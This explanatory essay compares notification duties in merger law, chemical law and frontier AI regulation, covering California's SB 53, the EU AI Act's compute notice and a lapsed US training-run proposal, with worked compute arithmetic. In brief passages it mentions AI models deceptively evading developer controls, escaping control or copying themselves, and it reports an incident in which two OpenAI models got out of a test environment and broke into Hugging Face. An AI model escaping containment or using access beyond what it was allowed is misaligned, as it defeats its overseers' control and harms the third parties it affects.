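# What regulators learn from AI notification rules that require no approval

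## How notification differs from approval and from publication

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell a government agency about an activity or event, but not to get the agency's permission. Such duties are common. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must tell two federal agencies before they complete it, and a chemical maker that learns one of its products may be dangerous must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have proposed or adopted similar duties for companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. California requires these companies to report certain safety incidents to the state, and the European Union requires them to report models that took a very large amount of computation to build.

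AI companies do much of their work in private, and often use new models internally before any customer sees them. Officials who know little about that work are badly placed to regulate it. A notification duty gives them information without requiring them to decide in advance whether each model may exist. The quality of that information depends on the details of the duty. There is little experience with such duties in AI law, but much more in merger and chemical law, where the main American statutes date from 1976.

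### Telling an agency, asking it, and telling everyone

Under an approval rule, an activity is unlawful until the agency approves it. Under a notification duty, the activity becomes lawful once the firm has sent its notice, or once a fixed time has passed after that. The two can be told apart by what happens if the agency receives the paperwork and does nothing, since the firm may eventually go ahead under a notification duty but not under an approval rule.

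By this test, a notification rule can include a waiting period, because the firm may proceed when the period ends, whether or not any official has read the notice. The agency cannot stop the activity by failing to act, but it may have separate powers to investigate, sue or ban, and a notice may prompt it to use them.

Publication differs from notification in who gets the information. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires both. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, that large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" on their websites, describing among other things how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also notify the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) by sending it a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summary is due every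 three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. The maximum fine for failing to do either is $1 million per violation.

Older notification laws differ in how much they make public. Federal law exempts merger filings from freedom-of-information requests and forbids the agencies to make them public, except in legal proceedings, though Congress can obtain them. For a new chemical, EPA must publish a short announcement within five working days of receiving the notice, usually giving only the general class of the substance and its intended uses.

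Voluntary disclosure also differs from notification, because a firm can decline without breaking the law. In 1998 EPA began a programme that invited companies to supply basic test data on chemicals produced in large amounts, but it could not penalise those that declined. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that companies had begun to provide data on about 2,800 chemicals but had not agreed to provide testing for 300 chemicals on the original list.

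The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is only partly voluntary. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do take on deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But a company that declines, as Meta has, must still show by other means that it complies with the EU AI Act, whose legal duties the code elaborates.

### Four kinds of duty

Notification duties differ mainly in when the notice falls due and what the firm may do in the meantime. There are four basic kinds:

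- A notice followed by a waiting period. The firm announces a plan, then holds off for a fixed time. Merger filings work this way.
- A notice with no wait. The firm informs the agency and carries on. Colorado, Indiana and Washington, for example, require some merging companies to send the state attorney general a copy of their federal filing, and the copy starts no waiting period of its own.
- Periodic reports, such as the quarterly summaries that California requires on internal use. The calendar sets the date, so a report falls due even when nothing dramatic has happened.
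- Reports of an event. The firm owes nothing until something occurs or comes to its attention, and then has a short time to tell the agency. California's incident reports are of this kind, and so are the substantial-risk notices that chemical companies owe EPA.

A single rule can combine features of several kinds of duty. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on very large AI training runs, the computations that produce AI models. The reports would have covered runs under way and runs planned for the following six months, so they would have served as both periodic reports and advance notice.

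People often describe notification as oversight "after the fact", which can mean after the firm has decided, after it has acted, or after somebody has been hurt. A merger filing, which is notification without approval, usually comes after the companies have signed an agreement but before they close the deal. A summary of risks from internal use can arrive after the company has been running the model for weeks, perhaps without causing harm. An incident report may follow an injury, although California's list also includes cases where a model deceptively evades its developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. An official who hears about a plan can still try to change it, but after an injury the official can only limit the damage or try to prevent another.

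### A merger, from filing to closing

The premerger filing comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Its rationale, according to Georgetown University lecture notes by Collins (2026), *Unit 6. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*, is that blocking or altering a harmful merger before it closes is much more effective than trying to repair the market afterwards.

The companies first check whether their deal is large enough to report; the 2026 threshold is $133.9 million. Up to $535.5 million, the duty to report also depends on the size of the companies. Above that figure, they must report unless an exemption applies. Buyer and seller normally each file with both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. According to the Global Legal Post's *Law Over Borders Comparative Guide* (2026), the law sets no filing deadline. None is needed, because the companies may not close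 the deal until they have filed and waited. They must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they intend in good faith to complete the deal, which should discourage companies from filing just to test an idea.

The companies do not have to argue on the form that their merger is lawful, or even calculate market shares. Collins considers the useful parts to be the transaction documents and the studies of competition and markets that each company prepared for its own directors and officers. If a company leaves out some of those studies, the filing is ineffective and the waiting period never starts. The agencies have sometimes made companies file again and repeat the whole process.

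A complete filing starts a waiting period of 30 days, or 15 days for a purchase out of bankruptcy or a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. The FTC and the Justice Department decide which of them will examine the deal. That agency can end the waiting period early, which it must announce publicly. It can also let the waiting period run out, or send each company a demand for more documents and data, known as a second request.

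A second request delays the deal until the companies have "substantially complied" and, typically, another 30 days have passed. The companies control part of the timetable because this second waiting period doesn't start until they hand over the material. Collins puts that stage at roughly 8 to 38 weeks. Companies that expect trouble can instead withdraw their first filing and resubmit it, which gives the agency another 30 days to decide whether to issue a second request.

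After that, the agency cannot delay the deal on its own authority. Under Section 18a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, only a federal district court can extend the wait further. To stop the merger, the agency must ask a court for an injunction. According to the FTC's guide to the process, the companies can close at the end of the waiting period unless a court orders otherwise.

The government does not approve a merger by letting the waiting period expire, though. Under the statute, it can still challenge the deal later, whatever the agency did or failed to do during the wait. Lawyers call such a deal "cleared", but Collins stresses that clearance brings no immunity. Such a challenge is legal but, according to the Global Legal Post's guide, highly unusual.

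The distinction between notification and approval matters a great deal for mergers that the agency never examines, because they can close when the first 30 days are up. In contested cases, the agency has to persuade a judge. Notification may still seem like approval to a company nine months into an investigation, because delay is expensive, a second request can demand millions of documents, and the FTC acknowledges that companies sometimes abandon a merger once they learn that a challenge is likely.

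### New chemicals, and what a missed deadline means

The rules for new chemicals began with much the same structure. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical for commercial use. The notice covers the chemical's identity, production method and volume, uses, disposal, and likely human exposure. The company must include any test data it already holds. EPA can extend the 90-day review by up to 90 days for good cause.

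For forty years, a firm that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA and wait, but it could proceed if EPA did not respond. The old wording, preserved in the U.S. Code (2011), barred a company from making the chemical unless it had submitted its notice 90 days ahead and supplied any test data that the law separately required. It did not require an EPA finding. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the company could start manufacturing after 90 days unless EPA had determined that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and had acted against it.

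Congress changed the default in 2016. The present text, section 2604 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, keeps the notice and the 90 days but adds a second condition. EPA must review the notice and make a finding, and the company may not manufacture until it does. The procedure now runs as follows:

1. The company submits its notice and pays a fee.
2. EPA reviews the chemical and reaches one of five findings, which EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* sets out.
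3. If EPA finds the chemical "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start at once, even if part of the 90 days remains.
4. If EPA finds that the chemical does present an unreasonable risk, it must act to protect against that risk, for instance by limiting or prohibiting production.
5. The other three findings cover too little information, a possible risk in the absence of sufficient information, and large volumes combined with substantial exposure or release. Each obliges EPA to issue an order that restricts or prohibits the chemical as far as protection requires. Where the order allows production, the company may begin on its terms.
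6. If EPA misses its deadline, it normally refunds the fee. It still has to make the finding, and the company still has to wait.

On the test above, the premanufacture notice has been the first step in an approval process since 2016, because the company cannot lawfully manufacture if EPA does nothing. EPA (2024) wrote the same condition into its procedural regulations. This is still a hard case, because the document is called a "notice", the company does not apply for a licence, EPA must decide on each notice, and several of the possible findings can let the company make its chemical under conditions. On this classification, premanufacture notices from before the amendment are evidence about how notification works, while the delays since then, which GAO found to be frequent, are evidence about approval.

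Congress returned to this argument in March 2026, when a Senate committee held a hearing on a draft bill to change the review of new chemicals. The committee's summary of the bill called the existing system an "approval process". Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, testified about the prospect of chemicals going ahead when EPA had missed a deadline. She compared it to the 1976 law, under which a chemical could enter commerce without restriction if EPA failed to act. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, in *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, largely disagreed with her reading. Apart from one "stewardship pathway", it saw no route to market in the draft for a chemical that EPA had not finished reviewing. The firm is not neutral, since its director of chemistry testified at the hearing for an industry coalition.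 But they were disagreeing about what happens when the deadline passes, which is the right question. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought substantive changes to the statute unlikely in the session that followed the November elections.

### How the law measures an AI model

Notification rules can use price to define which mergers must be reported and chemical formulas to define which substances must be. For AI models, lawmakers have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training.

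A modern AI model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets them. For a language model, the computer repeatedly has the model predict the next token (a fragment of text), measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A large run processes trillions of tokens.

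A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The total number of FLOP in a training run is the model's training compute. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

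Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, 25,000 chips need about 116 days.

A company has to plan and pay for a training run of this size, so it can estimate the total compute before it begins. That makes compute a convenient legal trigger, because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists.

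SB 53 defines a frontier developer using a threshold of 10^26 training operations. As Kodama and Chen explain, a company qualifies once it begins training such a model, so its duties can start before the model is finished. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year count as "large" and must also provide the published framework and the internal-use summaries. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, one-tenth of SB 53's. A company must give notice within two weeks of a model reaching that amount, or of learning that it will, which can be well before training ends.

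### The main duties compared

Some of the duties below are not in force. The US requirement to report training runs remained a proposal, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles the California law but allows only 72 hours for an incident report, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must the firm wait? |
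|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger filing | A deal above $133.9 million (2026), subject to company-size tests and exemptions | Before closing; no fixed filing date | FTC and Department of Justice | Yes: usually 30 days, and longer after a second request |
| Premanufacture notice | A plan to make or import a new chemical for commercial use | At least 90 days before manufacture | EPA | Yes: until EPA makes a finding. Before the 2016 amendment, 90 days unless EPA acted |
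| Substantial-risk notice | Information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk | Immediately | EPA | No |
| US training-run proposal (2024) | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a very large computing cluster, current or planned within six months | Every quarter | Commerce Department | No |
| EU notice | A general-purpose model that passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or that the company knows will pass it | Within two weeks | European Commission, whose AI Office supervises such models | No |
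| California incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | No |

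## What reports on training runs and internal use tell a government

Some notification duties apply while a company is still planning, training or trying out an AI model, before anything has gone wrong. Examples are the US proposal of 2024, the EU notice and California's summaries of internal use. The American and European duties depend on the amount of computation, so they are useful for identifying who is training a large model and roughly when. California's summaries cover what might go wrong while a company uses its own model, and they need not mention training.

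### The American plan for quarterly reports

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order used this term for large, broadly trained models that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster (machines networked to work together) also had to report its location and total computing power.

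The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency within the Commerce Department, set out the plan for regular reports in a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Bureau relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to study whether American industry can support national defence, so it had to show that its questions concerned defence. To bring safety tests within the Act, it argued that the military would need AI models that work reliably and resist cyberattack, and that the government had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

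Under the proposal, a company would email the Bureau every quarter if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or developing a cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The emails, due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, only had to identify the activity. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete response and seven days to clarify anything the Bureau still did not understand.

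A company's answers to the Bureau's questions contained most of what a safety official would want to know. The questions had to cover the company's training plans, its protection of the training process against sophisticated attackers, and who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters). They also had to cover the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or expose its weaknesses. The Bureau was interested in tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

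The Bureau expected the paperwork to take about 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Even if only a handful of companies shared that work, it would cost them little compared with a training run of this size.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had already tried the questions in a mandatory survey, which it sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. The survey collected information on the subjects in the executive order, which were training activities, security, possession of the weights, red-team results and computing clusters. The Bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls it a pilot survey. Neither the press release nor the proposed rule gives the number of companies that answered or any of the results, and the Defense Production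 Act generally forbids the government to publish such answers.

It is therefore hard to judge from outside what the government learned. One clue is the Bureau's estimate, in the proposed rule, that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its thresholds. That is a wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. The Bureau may have been protecting confidential answers, or it may not have known the number. The survey was also limited because the Bureau could send it only to companies it already knew about, whereas a standing duty to report makes companies identify themselves.

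The quarterly reports never began. The Bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the 1950 statute did not specifically call for reports on AI models, as the order had. The federal government has since actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. American experience with reports on training runs therefore consists of one confidential survey and a fairly detailed design for regular reports.

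### The European notice

The European duty is in force. Under the current text of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must give notice "without delay", and within two weeks at most, once a model meets the test or the company knows that it will. The formal test is whether the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A model that meets the test is classified as having "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk.

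The two weeks a company has to notify can start when it "knows" that a model will cross the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Because companies plan large runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start. If it is below, the company must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute in case the model crosses the threshold later.

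The notice can be very short. The guidelines call for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the company arrived at it, but not for test results, security measures or a training schedule.

A company that disputes its classification has to tell the Commission more than one that accepts it. When it gives notice, a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It should support this argument with actual or forecast scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. The company's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

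One notice may also cover a lot of later work. The Commission treats everything a company builds on the same large pre-training run as a single model, even after release. A developer could therefore spend a year making a model much more capable through further training without having to file a second notice under Article 52. The developer would still have to keep its risk assessment and documentation up to date, and the AI Office can request the documentation. But an official who had only the original notice would not learn of the change.

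The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) does not state how many notices have arrived. It reports that the AI Office has received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since August 2025. The duty to notify began on August 2 of that year, and the Commission expected companies already training or planning a qualifying model to notify it within two weeks. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to protection for trade secrets. The list would give outsiders an approximate count of models, but it need not show when each company gave notice or whether the Commission learned of the model some other way.

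The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information a year later, on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It had gained the power to enforce these duties three weeks earlier. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, says the requests were less simple than their title suggested, which was "Simple request for information". The European system therefore now resembles the American design, in which a brief notice identifies the company and the government asks questions to learn the rest.

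### Which computation counts

Consider a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

A training run 4% below the 10^26 threshold in the American proposal and in California's SB 53 is still almost ten times the European threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission.

Developers rarely stop after pre-training and commonly go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the better ones. If this adds 5% to the compute, the total rises by 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.008 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold. Whether the model legally crosses that threshold depends on which compute each rule counts.

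SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts the compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The model in the example would therefore be a frontier model in California. If it was the developer's largest model, that last 5% would also make the developer a frontier developer.

The American proposal is less clear. It defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But the threshold applies to "any AI model training run", and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not say whether to add the stages together. A company that treated pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate runs could argue that neither exceeded 10^26 and that it therefore did not have to report them.

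The European guidelines are the most detailed. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, and developers should generally count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer throws away. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. Developers may leave out tests that do not improve the model, failed experiments, and the training of separate "reward models", which score attempts during reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the training of a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation).

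Whether a developer counts the computation used to generate text can by itself decide whether the total passes 10^26 operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes three trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on one trillion of them. Generation and training then take 2.4 × 10^24 operations each, which together make up the extra 5%. A developer that counted only the training would report a total of 9.84 × 10^25 and stay under 10^26. Under the Commission's general rule, both would probably count. SB 53 and the American proposal have no comparable list of what to include, so whether both count under them would depend on interpretation.

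Real estimates are also much rougher than these. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. If the reported figure is 9.6 × 10^25, the true value could be from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. An honest company may not know which side of a threshold a model this close to it is on, and a company that would prefer not to report has some room to choose its assumptions.

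### How a training run can finish between reports

Large clusters have made training runs short in comparison with a quarterly calendar. A cluster at the American threshold can in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. With Nvidia's H100 chip, at the peak speed that the European Commission uses in its own examples, that is a cluster of about 100,000 chips. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the cluster achieves 40% of its theoretical speed, then:

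10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A run slightly larger than this, starting on April 20, would end around May 19. If companies had to report only what they had already done, the Bureau would first hear about the run on July 15, eight weeks after training ended. By then the company might have released the model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this by including planned activity in the notices. The notice due on April 15 would cover everything planned up to October 15, so a company that intended in April to start the run would have to mention it. Even if the Bureau sent questions the same day, the company could wait until May 15 to answer, with only a few days of training left. Officials would have much more time to learn about a run planned for September, because the April notice would include it too.

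A company could still decide on April 16 to begin a run and finish it in May without breaking the quarterly rule, since its next notice would not be due until July. Companies do not usually plan runs of this size in a week, so this gap probably matters more for runs that a developer brings forward or enlarges at short notice than for its flagship model. On a cluster ten times faster, though, the same computation would take about three days, and companies could start treating it as routine.

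The European duty does not follow a reporting calendar. On the 100,000-chip cluster, a model would pass 10^25 FLOP in under three days. If the two-week deadline ran only from that point, the notice could arrive when the 9.6 × 10^25 run was more than half finished. Counting from when the company knows the model will pass the threshold allows earlier notice, but does not guarantee it before training. If the company finishes its estimate the day before the run and takes the full two weeks, the notice arrives when the run is nearly half done. In any case, the Commission cannot use the notice to delay training, because Article 52 contains no waiting period.

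### What the size of a run leaves unknown

A government that receives a truthful notice of this kind learns that a particular company has trained, or is about to train, a model of roughly a given size. Officials who would otherwise learn of the model from a press release can use the notice to decide which companies to question and when to have testers ready.

A training compute figure does not establish what a model can do. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Better data or a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and the Commission's guidelines do not count the compute used in the research that discovered the method. A small model can also acquire abilities from a large one through distillation, and the guidelines exclude the large model's training from the small model's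 total.

Training compute also does not show how a model will behave, which may depend on the last stages of training and on what its developer connects it to. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Even a prompt notice of the models' training compute would not have warned the EU of the break-in, which is the kind of event that incident reporting duties are meant to cover.

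A training notice leaves out how the company uses the model after training. Employees might use it to answer questions, or they might give it access to the company's code and let it run experiments overnight. These uses carry very different risks, but the company would report the same compute figure for either.

### California's summaries of internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models, but it does not require them to tell the state when a training run has begun. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Cal OES web page through which companies submit the summaries, quotes the requirement in full.

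A summary about internal use need only address catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that this means the risk of a frontier model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Kodama and Chen's list of relevant dangers includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, and a model's escape from its developer's control. A summary can leave out ordinary security mistakes or unreliable work if the company sees no way they could lead to harm on that scale.

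The duty also lets the company decide most of what the summary contains. It does not list facts that must be included, such as which models employees are using, how many copies are running, what systems those copies can reach or which tests the company ran. One developer could send a detailed account of its evidence, and another could send a page concluding that the risk is low. Both would show what the company thinks could go wrong, which a figure for training compute cannot do. But Cal OES would see a summary of the assessment, not the assessment itself or the model.

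The summaries are usually quarterly. If a company sends one on May 15, finishes a model on May 19 and starts using it the next day, the state may not learn of that use until August. This delay could matter a great deal if the model is helping to build its successor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems to which California still has to respond. Such research would take place inside the company, and much could change in a quarter.

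The public does not see the summaries. Changes to the bill replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries to the state, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) says the summaries are also exempt from California's Public Records Act. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outside researchers from pointing out weak assessments.

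Cal OES has one way to compare a summary with events, which is the state's incident reporting form. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the form to record whether an incident was associated with internal use. If a company described a risk as remote in March and reported an internal incident of that kind in May, officials could ask what its assessment had missed.

The table compares what each duty would give an official who relied on it alone.

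| Question | US proposal (2024) | EU notice | California summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is training a large model? | Yes | Yes | Not directly; it identifies a large developer that uses one |
| How much compute? | More than 10^26 operations; the Bureau can ask for details | An estimate to two significant figures | Not required |
| When? | Current runs and those planned within six months | Notice within two weeks of knowing, but no training dates required | Not required |
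| What can the model do? | Red-team results, in answers to later questions | Only if the company contests its classification | Only as far as the company's summary covers it |
| How does the company use it internally? | Only if the Bureau asks | Not required | Risk from internal use, as the company assesses it |

### What companies could report before training

Several proposals would make the early notice more informative. The fullest list comes from Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. He takes as his starting point a voluntary promise that sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to assess risks before and during training where appropriate and to be open about how they do it. Before a frontier run, he suggests, a company could disclose:

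- the expected start and end dates, and the expected compute;
- a description of the training data, including how much of it is biological sequence data;
- the capabilities it expects, and whether they will approach any of its own risk thresholds;
- its plans for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, owner, energy source and computing power of the cluster;
- its physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures;
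- which teams, inside and outside the company, will test the model, and how much time and support they will have.

An EU notice contains only one of these items, the compute. The Bureau's questions would have covered several more, especially on security, though some of that information would have arrived after training had begun.

Belfield argues for a longer list mainly because officials can check the items against one another. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's size, data, compute and performance. If the planned duration, compute, dataset and expected capability are inconsistent, the government has a reason to ask more questions.

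Suppose the company training the model in the earlier example reports using 100,000 H100 chips for 28 days at 40% of their peak speed. Multiplying the number of chips by the time in seconds and by 40% of each chip's peak speed gives about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which matches the estimate from the model's 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens. If the company had instead reported four trillion tokens, the rule of thumb would give 9.6 × 10^24 operations, a tenth as much and just under the European threshold. An official with both sets of figures would notice the discrepancy.

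A mismatch between the figures might have an innocent explanation. Developers sometimes train on the same data repeatedly, and ten passes over four trillion tokens take as much compute as one pass over 40 trillion. The company might also have used the chips for other work for most of the month. Consistent figures don't prove much either, because the same company supplies all of them and could make them agree. The check is better at catching errors and careless omissions than deliberate false reporting.

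Companies have reasons to resist reporting more. Competitors could use training dates to estimate release dates, and compute to estimate costs. Detailed security information could help an attacker. Belfield wants companies to publish what they safely can and give the rest only to trusted recipients such as their home governments. He doubts that reporting would be a serious burden, since a company about to spend heavily on a training run already knows when and where it will happen. This argument is convincing for dates, chips and locations, but less so for expected capabilities. Belfield accepts that nobody can predict those perfectly, so he also wants companies to explain how they will watch for surprises.

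His list covers training and the tests around it, so it would not replace California's summaries. A government that received every item on the list would know in April about a training run due to finish in May, but might still not know in June that the company had started using the new model for its own research.

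## Thresholds and the activity that stays outside them

An agency that asked for notice of every merger or AI model would receive far more notices than it could read, and small firms would spend time on forms nobody needed. Notification duties therefore have a reporting threshold, which is the size, quantity or severity at which the duty begins. Lawmakers usually assume that anything below the threshold is too small to do much harm.

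Notification rules can miss harmful activity in two ways. First, some harmful activity is naturally small. A town's only two dialysis clinics may be worth just a few million dollars each, but if they merge, patients have nowhere else to go. Second, a firm may reshape an activity so that it falls below the threshold or outside the category the law covers. Lowering the threshold helps catch small activity but produces more notices. It does much less about a firm that can reshape its plans again.

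### What happened when Congress raised the merger threshold

Until 2001 the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act exempted deals worth less than $15 million if the smaller company also had less than $10 million in assets. Inflation gradually pushed more deals above the $15 million threshold. An amendment that took effect in February 2001 raised it to $50 million, and since 2005 it has grown with the economy. The amendment changed which mergers companies had to report to the FTC and the Justice Department, but not which mergers were illegal.

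In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used the amendment as a natural experiment, studying a sample of more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. He compared "newly exempt" deals, which needed a filing only before the change, with deals large enough to need one throughout. Within each group, he also compared mergers between competitors (companies with the same four-digit industry code) with all other mergers.

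Each comparison rules out a different explanation. If economic changes had encouraged competitors to merge, large mergers between competitors should also have increased. If small deals in general had become more attractive, small mergers between companies that do not compete should have increased too. Neither explanation accounts for any extra growth in small mergers between competitors, where the companies had the most to gain from escaping the agencies' attention.

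The yearly averages come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018):

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notices | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Newly exempt deals: completed mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Larger deals: notices | 1,240 | 950 |
| Larger deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |
| Larger deals: completed mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |

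The agencies investigated about one in 13 of the smaller mergers before the amendment and about one in 130 after it. The rate for larger deals stayed at roughly one in five. Part of the count for smaller deals is an estimate, because Wollmann could see only the Justice Department's investigations of unreported mergers and doubled them to allow for the FTC's.

Small mergers became less common as the boom of the late 1990s faded, but those between competitors held up much better than the rest. Wollmann estimates that the amendment led to about 324 additional mergers between competitors a year. The estimate drops to 235 if he leaves out deals above $150 million, and to 241 if he leaves out the software industry. Both of these lower estimates still amount to an increase of a fifth or more.

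The agencies opened about 150 fewer investigations a year, and competitors completed about twice that many extra mergers. Wollmann attributes the increase to lost deterrence, since some companies had never proposed mergers while they knew that officials would see their plans. A count of investigations therefore understates the effect of a notification duty.

Companies also disclosed less about their deals in public. Antitrust lawyers warn clients that announcing an exempt deal can alert the authorities to it, as Wollmann explains in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. By the end of his sample period, mergers without a published price had grown by nearly 50% relative to mergers with one. Officials who no longer received filings could not fully replace them by reading the business press.

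### Whether the extra mergers did harm

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that raising the threshold had led to more mergers and fewer investigations, but not that competition had suffered. Companies might have turned to smaller targets because they feared mistaken enforcement, or because a deal without a filing is cheaper.

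Stapp also objected that a four-digit industry code is a poor guide to which companies compete. Two companies with the same code may serve different cities. He cited a comparison of these codes with the markets in 80 cartel indictments. In 52 of them, the industry was at least 100 times as large as the affected market. Blocked mergers were also too rare to show a change in enforcement, at about 13 a year before the amendment and nine after it.

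The point about blocked mergers is the weakest of these, because companies usually restructure a merger that the government challenges rather than abandon it. Wollmann agreed with his critic on the main point. He had written in 2019 that his findings did not favour either threshold on their own, since he had not measured the harm or compared it with the savings.

Wollmann's later paper on dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, does measure harm. It covers 1996 to 2017, when American dialysis clinics changed owner about 4,000 times and only about half of these changes were reportable. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to nearby clinics, which makes the local market fairly easy to identify. Because Medicare sets most of the prices, clinics compete mainly on quality, so a loss of competition should show up in patients' health.

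For each takeover, Wollmann calculated the expected rise in the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. With shares in percent, the formula is:

increase in HHI = 2 × buyer's share × target's share

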